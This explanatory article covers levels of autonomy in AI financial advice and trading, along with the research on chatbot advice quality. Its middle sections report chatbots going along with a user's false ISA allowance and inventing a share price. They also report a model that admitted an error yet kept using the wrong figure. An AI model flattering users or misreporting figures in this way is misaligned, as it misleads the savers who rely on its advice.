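# Levels of Autonomy in AI Systems for Financial Advice and Trading

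## The four levels, from drafting advice to trading without approval

Levels of autonomy in financial AI describe how much of an investment decision people leave to a computer system. Some systems only summarise a fund's documents, and a person does everything else. Others propose a portfolio, or prepare an order and wait for someone to approve it. A few buy and sell in a client's account without anyone approving each trade. The same levels apply to a saver's retirement account and a bank's trading desk, although the sums, speeds and many of the rules differ.

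Credit scoring, fraud detection and quantitative trading all ran on algorithms long before language models arrived (Sisodia, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift*). *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) divides the history into algorithmic, machine-learning and "agentic" finance, based more on how much of the work the machine takes over than on how sophisticated the model is. Earlier systems applied a narrow rule or made a prediction, while newer ones can carry a task through several steps, from reading the news to sending an order.

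A robo-adviser, the older kind of system, is a service that uses fixed rules to turn a client's answers into a portfolio, and often to maintain it. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take steps such as reading an account or placing an order. Either one needs a mandate before it may trade for a client. A mandate is the set of instructions and limits within which a person or system may manage someone's money. It might allow only low-cost index funds, forbid borrowing, and keep shares between 55% and 65% of the account.

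*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no widely accepted definition of "AI agent". It contrasts OpenAI's wording, which stresses doing tasks independently for the user, with Anthropic's, which stresses the model's control over its own process and tools. Vendors use the term even more loosely. In *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, Mills (2026) observes that older rule-based workflows are now called "agentic" although they involve little real autonomy. Any survey that counts agents is therefore imprecise about what it counts.

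### The path of an order

For example, a client might have $100,000 in cash and a target of 60% shares and 40% bonds. An adviser first considers the client's income and debts, what the money is for, when the client will need it, and how large a loss the client could bear. The adviser then gives advice, which includes judging suitability, meaning whether an investment fits the client's finances, aims and ability to bear losses. The advice then becomes a proposed portfolio of specific products and amounts, here $60,000 in a share fund and $40,000 in a bond fund.

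The next step is approval. In an ordinary advised account, the client agrees to the trades. In a discretionary account, the client has signed a mandate beforehand, and the adviser decides alone within it. Someone then sends the order to a broker, a firm with permission to trade in the market for others. The broker's computers run pre-trade checks, which automatically test, for instance, whether the account holds enough cash or whether the order's size looks like a typing error. If the order passes, the broker routes it to an exchange, which executes it by matching the buyer with a seller. (Many individual bonds trade through dealers instead, but a bond fund listed on an exchange follows the same route as a share.) The last step is settlement, in which a clearing house works out who owes what, and the custodians that hold the securities exchange them for cash. In the United States, this normally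 happens one business day after the trade.

On a professional desk, the steps are much the same, but different people carry them out. A portfolio manager chooses investments under a fund's mandate, and a trader decides how to place the order, perhaps splitting a large purchase into many small ones to avoid pushing up the price.

Computers have long handled most of what happens after an adviser or trader sends an order. The debate over autonomy is about the earlier steps, especially choosing a particular trade and releasing it. A mistake exists only on paper until the order is released, but once the trade is executed, the client owns the result.

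### Who decides and who acts

Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, sets out four levels of autonomy and describes them for several lines of financial business. Two of those lines appear below, with the closest human role from another scheme.

| Level | Who decides on the trade | Who carries it out | Wealth management | Trading | Nearest human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assist | A person | A person | Surface information | Retrieve market data | Operator |
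| Recommend | A person, starting from the system's proposal | A person | Recommend an allocation | Propose trades | Collaborator or consultant |
| Act with approval | A person, by approving | The system | Execute an approved rebalance | Submit approved orders | Approver |
| Act autonomously | The system, within limits set in advance | The system | Rebalance autonomously | Execute and adapt | Observer |

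Rebalancing, which runs through the wealth-management column, means buying and selling to bring a portfolio back to its target shares.

A level describes a single action rather than a whole product. One piece of software may draft letters, recommend a fund and reinvest dividends without asking, and so operate at three levels. Han gives an example from lending, in which an agent that summarises an applicant's file leaves the decision with a loan officer, while the same agent with authority to refuse the loan exposes the bank to later demands for an explanation. In Han's view, the more authority a firm hands over, the more evidence it must keep.

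It also matters who the approving person in the definitions is, since it may be the client, the adviser or a trader. Under a discretionary mandate, an adviser can approve each of the system's trades while the client learns of them only in a quarterly statement. A firm can therefore advertise human approval without promising that the client will be the one who approves.

The roles in the last column come from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which starts from the user's role instead of the system's authority. The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and it describes five roles for the user. An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent and can take over its share of the work at any time. A consultant offers feedback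 and preferences while the agent leads. The agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck, lacks a password or has reached a consequential step. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

Mills applies these roles to everyday finance. For a customer acting as an operator, the system summarises the terms of an account. For a collaborator, it compares savings products as the customer refines the request. For a consultant, it builds a plan for switching provider and asks for the customer's preferences. For an approver, it prepares a transfer for sign-off. For an observer, it carries out actions the customer has agreed to and logs them for review. The main concerns are at first accuracy and undue reliance, and then the system's influence over choices the customer still formally makes. An approver depends heavily on how well someone set the permissions. When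 the customer only observes, the hard questions are about consent, responsibility and redress.

The schemes agree about the operator but differ after that. In Feng and colleagues' account, a consultant's agent is already carrying out its plan and checks in with the user along the way. Mills describes the consultant stage in one place as AI that compares options and recommends "while the human decides", and in another as a system that carries out tasks and seeks guidance when necessary. The first description fits the Recommend level, but the second, if the tasks include trades, is much closer to acting autonomously with a person on call.

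Approval causes a similar difficulty. In Han's table, the system executes a rebalance that someone has approved. Feng and colleagues describe an approver who signs off only on consequential actions, and they concede that an agent may struggle to identify them. Suppose a client asks to approve any trade above $5,000 and the agent makes twenty trades of $1,000. The agent has behaved correctly under Feng and colleagues' description, but under Han's definitions it has acted autonomously twenty times.

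The observer roles also differ. Feng and colleagues give the observer no means of steering the agent, whereas Mills has the system work within boundaries that someone sets beforehand. The fourth level here follows Mills, because a client who can change the mandate or withdraw the money always has some control. Feng and colleagues' "user" may also be another AI agent, so their approver need not be human. In the four levels used here, approval always means approval by a person.

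Finally, unlike the scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, the four levels measure control over money, however long the system worked alone beforehand. The paper's example is a research report, and an agent that does all the reading, analysis and writing without help is at the top level. If the same agent answers a question about an investment, and a person reads the answer and places the trades, it is only at Assist, or at Recommend if the answer names a portfolio.

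### Why a better model need not have more freedom

An AI system's autonomy is separate from its capability. A few lines of code can rebalance a portfolio unsupervised, selling whatever has risen above its target share and buying whatever has fallen below on the first trading day of each quarter, but the program cannot read a client's letter or explain a bond. A leading language model can do both, yet the firm may still confine it to drafting. Feng and colleagues base their scheme on this distinction. For a given model, set of tools and environment, the developer chooses how often the agent must stop to involve its user. They treat access as a further variable. An agent that runs all day with only a calculator has a lot of autonomy but little power, and an agent with read-only access to a brokerage account cannot place a trade however well it reasons.

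The separation is less certain to hold in practice. Mills regards advancing capability as the main reason finance is moving along the spectrum, and cites measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In March 2024, leading models could complete about half the time software tasks that take people roughly four minutes. By February 2026, they could do the same with tasks that take twelve hours. Better models make delegation more attractive, but the 2026 surveys suggest that autonomous trading by language models did not become common in the same period, so capability is probably not the only factor.

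A simple rule has an advantage at the higher levels because its owner can work out in advance what it will do in almost any market, and can check by replaying last year's prices. Language models may give different answers to similar questions, as Mills notes, which does little harm in a draft but more in a trading order. The rule's weakness is that it ignores whatever its author left out. It will rebalance on schedule for a client who has died, or who wrote last week to say that she had lost her job. A more capable system might notice the letter, but that helps only if it also has the authority to stop or a person to tell.

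### Size, speed and whether an action can be undone

Two systems at the same level can carry very different risks. The most obvious reason is that they may manage different amounts of money. A 1% loss is $1,000 in the client's $100,000 account and $10 million in a $1 billion fund. Risk also depends on which trades the mandate allows. A client who buys ordinary funds without borrowing cannot lose more than they put in, but losses can exceed that amount if the mandate permits borrowing or short selling, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less.

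The faster a system trades, the more times a fault can repeat before somebody sees it. Two systems could have the same model, the same level of autonomy and the same error, which costs $10 a trade. If one system trades once a quarter, the error costs $40 a year, and there are months to find it. If the other trades every minute of the 390-minute session on US stock exchanges, the error costs $3,900 in a day, nearly 4% of the client's money.

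The sender can cancel an order while it waits in the market. After execution, the only general remedy is to trade in the opposite direction at whatever price the market then offers, and the client may owe tax as a result. Mills expects retail firms to sort tasks by risk, automating more of those that are routine and easy to reverse and putting stronger controls on actions that are valuable or material to the customer.

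Sisodia puts the same idea into a grid. One axis combines consequence with reversibility, and the other is how well someone can independently verify the output. Where consequences are high and verification is weak, people make the decision and AI mostly retrieves and summarises information. Where consequences are high but verification is stronger, AI can recommend or prepare an action, but a person must approve it. Low-consequence work with weak verification stays experimental, and a person reads the output before anyone uses it. Only work that is low in consequence, easy to reverse and easy to verify runs automatically, within limits and with a way to roll it back.

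Sisodia presents the grid as a synthesis of other people's findings, not as a regulatory standard. Its first axis combines how much an action matters with whether it can be reversed, and these don't always go together in trading. A $200 purchase of a share fund matters little, yet nobody can reverse it at the original price. Nor does the grid have a natural place for a $50 million order still waiting in the market, which matters a great deal but can be cancelled with one message. The grid is still useful because it also covers whether anyone can check the output before it takes effect.

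For the client with $100,000, each level moves one more piece of work from the person to the system.

| Level | What the system does | What people do | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assist | Summarises the client's finances and drafts notes on funds | The adviser builds the portfolio, the client agrees, the adviser places the orders | A wrong or missing fact in fluent prose |
| Recommend | Proposes $60,000 in a named share fund and $40,000 in a named bond fund | Adviser and client accept or change the proposal, then the adviser places the orders | A poor fit for this client that nobody challenges |
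| Act with approval | Prepares both orders and sends them after a yes | The client reads and approves | A yes without a real check |
| Act autonomously | Buys both funds and later trades to keep the mix near 60/40 | The client sets the mandate; the client or firm watches the results and can stop the system | A mistake that takes effect, and repeats, before anyone sees it |

Suppose this client had mentioned needing $30,000 for a house deposit in the spring, and the system missed it. At Assist, an adviser who remembers the conversation has a fair chance of noticing the gap in the summary. At Recommend, the adviser sees a 60/40 proposal and must think of the deposit unprompted. At the third level, the client sees two orders that add up correctly. At the fourth, the system invests the deposit with everything else, putting $18,000 of it into shares, and a 20% fall in share prices would reduce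 it by $3,600. These trades would all pass a check against the 60/40 target, because the error is in the facts used to set the target.

### How far financial firms have moved

By 2026 most financial firms used AI, but very few let it trade on its own. The widest survey is *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. It gathered responses from 628 financial institutions, AI vendors and regulators in 151 jurisdictions between October 2025 and January 2026, according to Fintech News. Mills cites its finding that 81% of firms were adopting AI at some level, and Retail Banker International reports that 52% were experimenting with agentic AI, which can mean almost anything from a small trial upwards.

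*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, asked firms what their AI agents were allowed to do. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports the results. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full questionnaire, and 80% of those had deployed agents. Firms could report several kinds of use, and 80% had agents that support decisions, 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, which can start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement. No more than 9% used agents, or expected to within the following year, for sensitive work such as executing trades, making payments or approving outcomes for customers.

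In a sample of 105 firms, 2% is about two firms and 9% is about nine. The regulators treat the results as evidence only about the firms that took part. The 2% also doesn't correspond exactly to the fourth level, because an agent that executes actions within predefined rules may also be acting without approval. Some of the 46% may therefore belong at that level, though the most widely deployed types were productivity and coding agents, whose actions seldom move a client's money. Sisodia reports from the 2024 edition that 2% of AI uses were fully autonomous, but the new figure is a share of firms, so the matching numbers do not show that autonomy stayed the same.

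The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, reports much higher figures. According to CIO Dive's summary of its June 2026 report, 62% of financial firms had deployed agents, and 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. The gap is most likely due to differences in what "autonomy" means. An agent that updates a customer's record under a fixed rule is autonomous in a loose sense but falls well short of the British survey's top category. The British survey is more useful for judging how close firms are to unsupervised trading, because it separates kinds of authority and asks specifically about trades. It also found gaps in the safeguards that autonomy would need. While 94% of the firms that completed the full survey had firm-wide AI policies or standards, only around half reported continuous monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems.

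Reporting on professional trading supports the same conclusion. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a November article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which draws on the *Financial Times*. Such a policy still allows heavy automation, because software that splits an order into pieces does not choose what to buy. Lyudvig (2026), in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*, reports that nearly half of the firms in a capital-markets survey regularly used generative AI. Traders told St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts*, that the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships would keep them in work for a while. They have an interest in that forecast, but the reported policies of these banks and funds are consistent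 with it.

Financial firms are still moving towards more delegation. Almazora (2026), in *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*, describes large American banks giving agents jobs in trading, treasury and wealth management, with advisory work to follow. Gong expects "bounded autonomy" in the near term, with agents working as supervised assistants, monitors and tightly limited execution tools. In retail investing, robo-advisers have rebalanced clients' accounts under fixed rules for years without asking about each trade, and the broker Robinhood already lets AI agents place orders for its customers.

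## How AI drafts advice and proposes a portfolio

Drafting is the simplest thing an AI system does with an investment question. Someone types the question and a few facts about the client, and the model writes a reply. In an advice firm, the reply might become the first draft of a letter or a note for a meeting. At home, the client often types the question and is the only person who reads the reply.

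The software may first search the web or the firm's own documents and add the passages it finds to the question. The model then writes its reply a fragment at a time, choosing each fragment as a likely continuation of everything before it. The reply will probably repeat last month's savings rate if the retrieved page shows it, and the model may produce a plausible rate if no page shows one. Newer models often search again to check their own figures, which helps, but the final check is left to the reader.

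Only 9% of consumers in Britain use traditional financial advice, so the alternative to a chatbot is often no advice at all. Mills reports that about 26% of consumers trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, and that 1 in 5 UK adults are open to AI making decisions for them. Demand is strongest for debt advice, pensions and investments, where choices feel complex or the stakes are high. Few people know that formal routes to redress do not cover general-purpose chatbots.

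Estimates of use vary with the question asked. Lloyds Bank estimates that more than 28 million British adults used chatbots for financial guidance in the past year, according to Raconteur. The consumer organisation Which? found that 17% of the people it surveyed rely on AI for financial advice. UKTN (2025) reports this more exactly as about one in six British users of AI relying on it "always or often" for financial matters. Both results can be true if most people ask occasionally and only a minority depend on the answers.

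### What goes wrong in a draft

The most obvious failures are factual errors. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) catalogued these in detail in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, written for the CNMV, Spain's securities regulator. Every month from April 2025 to January 2026, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score the 35 companies in Spain's main share index. One reply used the accounts of Amadeus Fire, a German staffing company, instead of those of Amadeus IT Group, which makes travel software. Another used a closing price of 18.40 that appeared nowhere in the available data. A third combined 2025 earnings with a 2024 share price. One model inferred that a company's shares cost 22 times earnings from an article that only described the company as overvalued. Sometimes a model acknowledged a mistake but kept using the wrong figure.

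Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk give no error rates because the rates depend heavily on the prompt and the model. They found that errors became less common over the ten months as newer versions replaced older ones, but had not disappeared by January 2026. The errors were hard to spot because the explanations read just as smoothly when the numbers were wrong.

Savings rates cause similar trouble. In the Which? podcast *Can AI replace financial advice?*, Rowe interviews the data journalist Josh Wilson, who put 15 common money questions to five chatbots and had Which? specialists mark the replies. When Wilson asked for the best savings rates, some of the recommended accounts did not exist. The chatbots did much better on how equity release works and how much the state pension pays, where many public pages give the same stable answer. The best savings rate can change within a week or two, and a model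 may not be able to identify the newer of two pages.

A draft can also be accurate in every sentence but wrong for the client, because the client left something out and the model didn't prompt for it. In *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026), 1,000 American adults wrote the prompts they would send to a chatbot. Their descriptions of their finances averaged 43 words, only 34% of the descriptions included a dollar amount, and only 6% of respondents mentioned needing ready access to their money. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 raised the subject in 84% of its replies, usually with the standard advice to keep an emergency fund. That advice is sensible, but a fund covering some months of expenses would not include the example client's $30,000 house deposit.

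Chatbots sometimes ask for missing facts. When Wilson asked how much he could borrow for a mortgage, most of the tools gave some basic information and then asked about his income and savings. He also asked about travel insurance for an existing medical condition, without saying that he was in Britain. ChatGPT and Gemini both replied that insurers look back over the previous 60 to 180 days, which is the American practice. British insurers generally ask about at least the last two to five years. The tools probably asked about income because they couldn't calculate a mortgage without it, whereas they could answer the insurance question by assuming American practice. Missing facts may therefore matter most when the model can answer without them.

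Models also tend to go along with what the user believes or wants, which researchers call sycophancy. MoneyWeek's *Can you rely on artificial intelligence for financial advice?* reports that in September 2025 Which? put 40 questions on money, consumer rights and other subjects to six AI tools. One asked how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a British account with tax-free returns. The real allowance is £20,000. Which? reports that ChatGPT and Copilot accepted the false figure and advised on investing all of it, while Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it. TechRound lists the overall marks: 71% for Perplexity, 70% for the AI summaries in Google's search results, 69% for Gemini, 68% for Copilot, 64% for ChatGPT and 55% for Meta AI. These marks cover every subject, so they don't measure financial advice alone, and Meta AI corrected the ISA figure despite scoring lowest overall.

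In investment advice, agreeing with the user is harder to separate from serving them well. Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 recommended more individual shares and cryptocurrency to men than to women, and that the whole difference came from the interests men and women had expressed in their prompts. These recommendations were small, averaging 2–3% of financial wealth where they appeared, and most of the recommended risk was in diversified funds. Prompts that mentioned inflation or a recession led to about 2 percentage points less in equities (shares) and 4 points more in saving. Choukhmane and colleagues regard this as reasonable caution, but it also means that someone who writes on a day of bad headlines may get a more cautious plan than they would have a week earlier.

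Finally, the same question can produce different answers, partly because the software picks each fragment of text with some randomness. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk saw a company's score change between equivalent prompts, and a model consult dozens of sources for one request but only two for a comparable one. Current models are steadier when asked for a single figure, such as the share of savings to hold in equities. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts twice to seven models, and the recommended share changed by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points on average. It changed much more when the client answered one question differently.

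### From a questionnaire to a portfolio

A robo-adviser avoids several of these failures by asking every client the same questions and applying a fixed rule to the answers. The questions usually cover age, income, savings, when the client will need the money, and how they would react if the portfolio lost a fifth of its value. The robo-adviser assigns points to each answer, adds them up to get a risk score, and uses the score to choose one of a few ready-made portfolios.

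Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 and each 20-point band corresponds to one of five portfolios, with 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% in equities. A client who scores 58 gets the 60% portfolio. If one slightly bolder answer raises the score to 61, the client gets the 80% portfolio, and $20,000 of a $100,000 account moves from bonds to equities. A service with more portfolios has smaller steps, but every service has to decide how many points each answer is worth. Earlier research that Bakshi and colleagues cite found that robo-advisers turn short questionnaires into portfolios in very different ways.

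The score also combines willingness to take risk with capacity to take it. Willingness is a preference that only the client can state, while capacity depends on circumstances such as income, other savings and the date of a house purchase. If a questionnaire simply adds the points, a client who is comfortable with risk can score high despite needing the money for a house deposit within months. A more careful design scores willingness and capacity separately and uses the lower of the two.

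The provider must also decide how much equity belongs with each score. The standard formula, which goes back to Robert Merton's work in 1969, is:

w = (expected excess return) / (risk aversion × variance)

Here w is the share of the portfolio in equities. The expected excess return is how much more equities are expected to earn each year than a safe asset. Variance is the square of volatility, which measures how widely yearly returns spread around their average. Risk aversion measures how strongly the client dislikes that spread, and zero means the client does not mind it.

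The formula comes from balancing expected return against risk. Putting a share w into equities adds w × (expected excess return) to the portfolio's expected return. The penalty for risk, given the client's aversion to it, is ½ × (risk aversion) × w² × variance. The added return grows in proportion to w and the penalty grows with its square, so the first dollars in equities are worth their risk, but each further dollar adds less net benefit. The best share is the point where one more dollar adds as much to the penalty as to expected return, and solving for w gives the formula.

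With an excess return of 4%, volatility of 16% and risk aversion of 2.6, the variance is 0.16² = 0.0256, and w = 0.04 / (2.6 × 0.0256), or about 60%. That is the example client's portfolio, if the bond fund counts as the safe asset. If the provider lowers its excess return estimate to 3%, w drops to about 45%, and $15,000 moves from the share fund to the bond fund even though nothing about the client has changed. The table shows the equity share for other values, with volatility still at 16%.

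| Expected excess return | Risk aversion 2 | Risk aversion 2.6 | Risk aversion 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 59% | 45% | 23% |
| 4% | 78% | 60% | 31% |
| 5% | 98% | 75% | 39% |

Past returns vary too much to show whether 3% or 4% is the better estimate. If yearly returns are independent, the typical error in a 100-year average is 16% divided by the square root of 100, or 1.6 percentage points, which is larger than the 1-point difference between the estimates. A precise-looking portfolio therefore depends on the provider's judgement about markets, which the client seldom sees.

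Risk aversion is just as uncertain, and nobody can observe it directly. In practice, a provider can run the formula once for each risk score and store the results, so that the client sees only the questionnaire and the portfolio. The formula also leaves out future wages. For most workers, these resemble steady bond income, which is one reason advisers suggest more equities to the young. Choukhmane and colleagues used an economic model that includes wages to estimate the risk aversion that best explains GPT-5.2's advice, and got 5.3. With that value and a 4% excess return, the simple formula would put only about 29% in equities, whereas GPT-5.2's advice averaged about 65%.

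A model's answers about its own choices can also bear little relation to the advice it gives. *Artificial Finance* (Erdem and Ashok, 2025) put lottery questions to models including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, and most of the answers were close to risk-neutral (a risk aversion of zero). An adviser who applied that attitude to clients would put all their money in equities. The comparison is loose because the models tested were older than GPT-5.2, but testing a model's own attitude to risk is a poor substitute for testing its advice.

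### How much depends on one answer

A language model can propose a portfolio without any formula, so researchers have to infer which client facts affect its proposal. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) generated 1,000 artificial client profiles in which age, income, savings and other facts varied almost independently. They asked GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4 to build each client a portfolio from the same 20 products. They then fitted a simpler statistical model that predicted the allocations from the client facts, and measured how much each fact contributed to the predictions.

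For most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance carried 57% to 88% of the predictive weight. Age and investment timeline mattered much less, and income hardly mattered at all. The full GPT-5.4 model spread the weight more evenly. To measure how concentrated the weight was, Ross and Lo squared each fact's share and added up the squares, which gives 1 when a single fact has all the weight. GPT-4o's equity allocations scored 0.78, about the same as if one fact had 88% of the weight.

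The models' strong dependence on risk aversion is not absurd in itself, because risk aversion is the only input to the textbook formula that comes from the client. Ross and Lo object that suitable advice must reflect the client's whole situation, and that no sensible rule for doing so would reduce to one question. The house deposit example supports their objection, since a client can be entirely willing to take risks and still need $30,000 in cash by the spring.

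Heavy reliance on one answer matters more because many people change that answer. Bakshi and colleagues used an American survey that asked 3,712 people the same risk question in 2007 and 2009, with four possible answers ranging from taking "substantial financial risks" to taking none. In the second interview, 41% chose a different answer. The researchers then gave seven models the details of 800 of the households, changing only the answer to the risk question. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, xAI's Grok 4.7 and Mistral Large 4.

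The recommended equity share moved by 10 to 16 points on average across all households, depending on the model. Among households whose answer had changed, it moved by 24 to 35 points, or $24,000 to $35,000 of the example client's money. For clients under 40, it moved by about 20 points on average, twice as much as for clients aged 60 and over, because the models limit equities for older clients whatever they answer. The 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews, so some people had probably changed their minds for good reason. But a separate group answered a similar question twice within six months, with no crisis in between, and the models' advice still moved by 11 to 18 points for them.

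Some movement is right, since a changed answer does carry information. Bakshi and colleagues estimated how much with a standard result from the theory of psychological testing. If ρ is the correlation between the first and second answers, and R² is the share of the variation in answers that other client facts explain, then an adviser should count only a fraction λ of any surprising answer:

λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

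In the American survey, ρ was 0.47 and R² was 0.21, so λ is 0.26 / 0.79, or about one third. A one-step change in the answer should therefore shift the adviser's estimate of the client's attitude by about a third of a step. By this standard, the models reacted 2.4 to 3.3 times as strongly as they should have. Unlike the swings themselves, that result depends on several assumptions, including that the correlation is a fair measure of reliability and that each model's response to an answer labelled "very reliable" shows how the model would adjust the portfolio to the client's true attitude. If the answers were much more reliable, with ρ at 0.8, the models' reactions would be only 1.1 to 1.5 times as strong as they should be.

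Warning the models in the prompt that answers to the risk question were unreliable reduced most of the swings in their advice, but it also raised the equity share for clients who had refused all risk from 4% to 22%. For clients whose caution was real, this overrode a clear instruction. Having the model ask the client about a changed answer worked far better. In a scripted test, a one-step change in the answer moved the advice by 33.5 points when the model replied at once. When the model asked first, the advice moved by only 1.9 points if the client said the change was a mistake, and the model still responded in full if the client confirmed it. Real clients will give vaguer replies than the script did, but this check adds only one question.

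Human advisers have the opposite weakness and often give similar portfolios to quite different clients, according to research cited by Bakshi and colleagues. In other research they cite, a language model responded to a client's stated risk tolerance about three times as strongly as human advisers did. One reason for the similar portfolios may be that professional advisers strongly tend to recommend portfolios like their own, as Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025) found in an experiment.

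### Proposals compared with robo-advisers and index funds

Early comparisons with robo-advisers were favourable to language models. In the study by Fieberg and Hornuf, GPT-4's portfolios took account of a client's circumstances, and their past risk-adjusted returns matched those of a professionally managed benchmark. However, the portfolios leaned towards the client's home country and varied little with how long the client planned to invest. CESifo's *Mr. AI Will See You Now*, an account of this work, judges the advice to be on a par with that of low-cost automated services and adds that GPT-4 saves clients the advisory fee.

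Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, repeated the exercise with 32 models and 64 investor profiles. The suggested portfolios again matched the past performance of professionally managed ones, and larger models adapted more to the client than smaller ones. Some results again suggested a tilt towards the home country. However, comparisons of past performance favour language models, because their training text already records which shares went up, information that was not available to a robo-adviser whose rules were set years ago.

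In *Biased echoes*, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann asked ChatGPT 3.5, Copilot and Gemini how to invest $10,000 for people of three ages and three levels of risk tolerance, repeating each prompt ten times. They compared the contents of the 270 portfolios with those of a Vanguard index fund, which holds a whole market, in this case shares from around the world.

| | Chatbot portfolios | World index fund |
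|---|---|---|
| In US shares | Over 93% | 59% |
| In the three most heavily traded shares | Up to 28% | 9% |
| In single shares or actively managed funds | Over 51% | None |
| Yearly fund costs | Higher | 0.07% |

The extra concentration did not bring better results. Over the following 18 months, when technology shares did very well, the ChatGPT and Gemini portfolios had risk-adjusted returns statistically no different from the index fund's, and Copilot's were worse. A client with $100,000 pays $100 a year for each extra 0.1% in fund costs. But a chatbot charges no management fee, so someone who uses one instead of a robo-adviser that charges, for example, 0.25% a year may still pay less overall.

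Adding instructions to the prompt helped only partly. When the prompt asked ChatGPT to avoid common mistakes such as poor diversification and active management, the share in US assets fell to about 80%, and the preference for heavily traded shares largely disappeared. When the prompt asked only for no management fees, more than 48% of the money remained in individual shares and active funds. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) likewise found that models kept favouring certain products, such as Apple and Microsoft shares, after prompts meant to remove the bias.

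These are old models. Winder and colleagues repeated the first test on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found the same problems, but those models are also several generations behind. Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 recommended mostly diversified funds, and they got similar results with Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra. Better models probably explain part of the difference, and the wording of the question may also contribute. Winder and colleagues asked for a table of named investments with ticker symbols, which invites a list of well-known companies, whereas the prompts in the later study came from ordinary people describing their lives. The later study also doesn't report how much of the diversified funds is American, so it doesn't show that the home-country tilt has gone.

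GPT-5.2 favoured round numbers, and 31% of its recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%. In retirement, it almost never advised withdrawing more than 4% of savings a year, following a popular rule of thumb, even where an economic model implied higher spending. After a job loss, its advice implied cutting spending by about half, although the simulated clients had savings to draw on. A fuller prompt that set out the client's finances and asked for professional planning reduced these faults. Even with that prompt, GPT-5.2 decided only where new savings should go and did not adjust the mix of existing investments.

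Ross and Lo found that all four of their models spread money across more kinds of investment when they searched the web first, but the three GPT-5.4 models also gave different clients more similar portfolios. This is probably because the searches led them to the same current products.

The evidence on bias against particular groups is also mixed. Fieberg and colleagues found no sign of discrimination by gender, but Choukhmane and colleagues found that men were recommended higher equity shares than women. They added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random to prompts that did not mention gender. They concluded that about a third of the gap in diversified equities came from the model responding differently to prompts that were identical except for the stated gender, and the rest from differences in what men and women wrote. The two studies used different models and kinds of prompt, and either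 difference could explain the disagreement.

Picking individual shares is a harder test than spreading money across funds. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk turned each month's scores into a portfolio that bought the five highest-scoring Spanish companies and bet against the five lowest. With a simple question an ordinary investor might ask, the portfolios beat the index by an average of 0.35% a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Detailed instructions raised the figure to 2.24%, and having a person correct the model's errors raised it to 3.04%. In this test, the result depended heavily on the skill of the person asking, which the savers most likely to rely on a chatbot are unlikely to have. The test covered only ten months in one national market, which is too little to establish that anyone can repeat those gains.

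### When the provider profits from the proposal

A portfolio can also reflect the interests of the company that designed it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, brought a case of this kind in June 2022 over Schwab Intelligent Portfolios. The broker Charles Schwab advertised this robo-adviser as having no advisory or hidden fees. Every portfolio kept between about 6% and nearly 30% of the client's money in cash. Schwab moved the cash to its own bank, lent it out, and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

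According to the SEC, Schwab told clients between March 2015 and November 2018 that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash in their portfolios. Schwab's own data showed that in most market conditions the cash would leave clients with lower returns for the same risk. Three Schwab companies paid $187 million, including a $135 million penalty, to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

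For a client with $100,000, a 10% cash holding is $10,000. If the rest of the portfolio earns 4 percentage points more than the cash, the holding costs the client $400 a year. That equals a 0.4% fee, but it never appears on a statement as a charge. The allocation formula has no term for the provider's revenue, but a provider can require every portfolio to hold a minimum amount of cash, whatever the client answers. The client is unlikely to suspect anything, because holding some cash looks prudent.

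Such an interest could be harder to find in a language model, since there may be no written rule for a regulator to read. Choukhmane and colleagues found Vanguard products in 7% of GPT-5.2's replies and iShares funds in 3.4%, although fewer than 3% of the people asking had named a specific ticker. This may be because these large fund ranges appear often in the text the model learned from, but the reply could look the same if a fund company had paid for the mention. Mills warns that whoever controls the AI that customers use may influence which products they see and how those products are ranked. MoneyWeek reports that in the Which? test, ChatGPT and Perplexity responded to a question about claiming a tax refund by showing links to companies that charge for the service alongside a link to the free government one.

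### When a draft becomes a proposal

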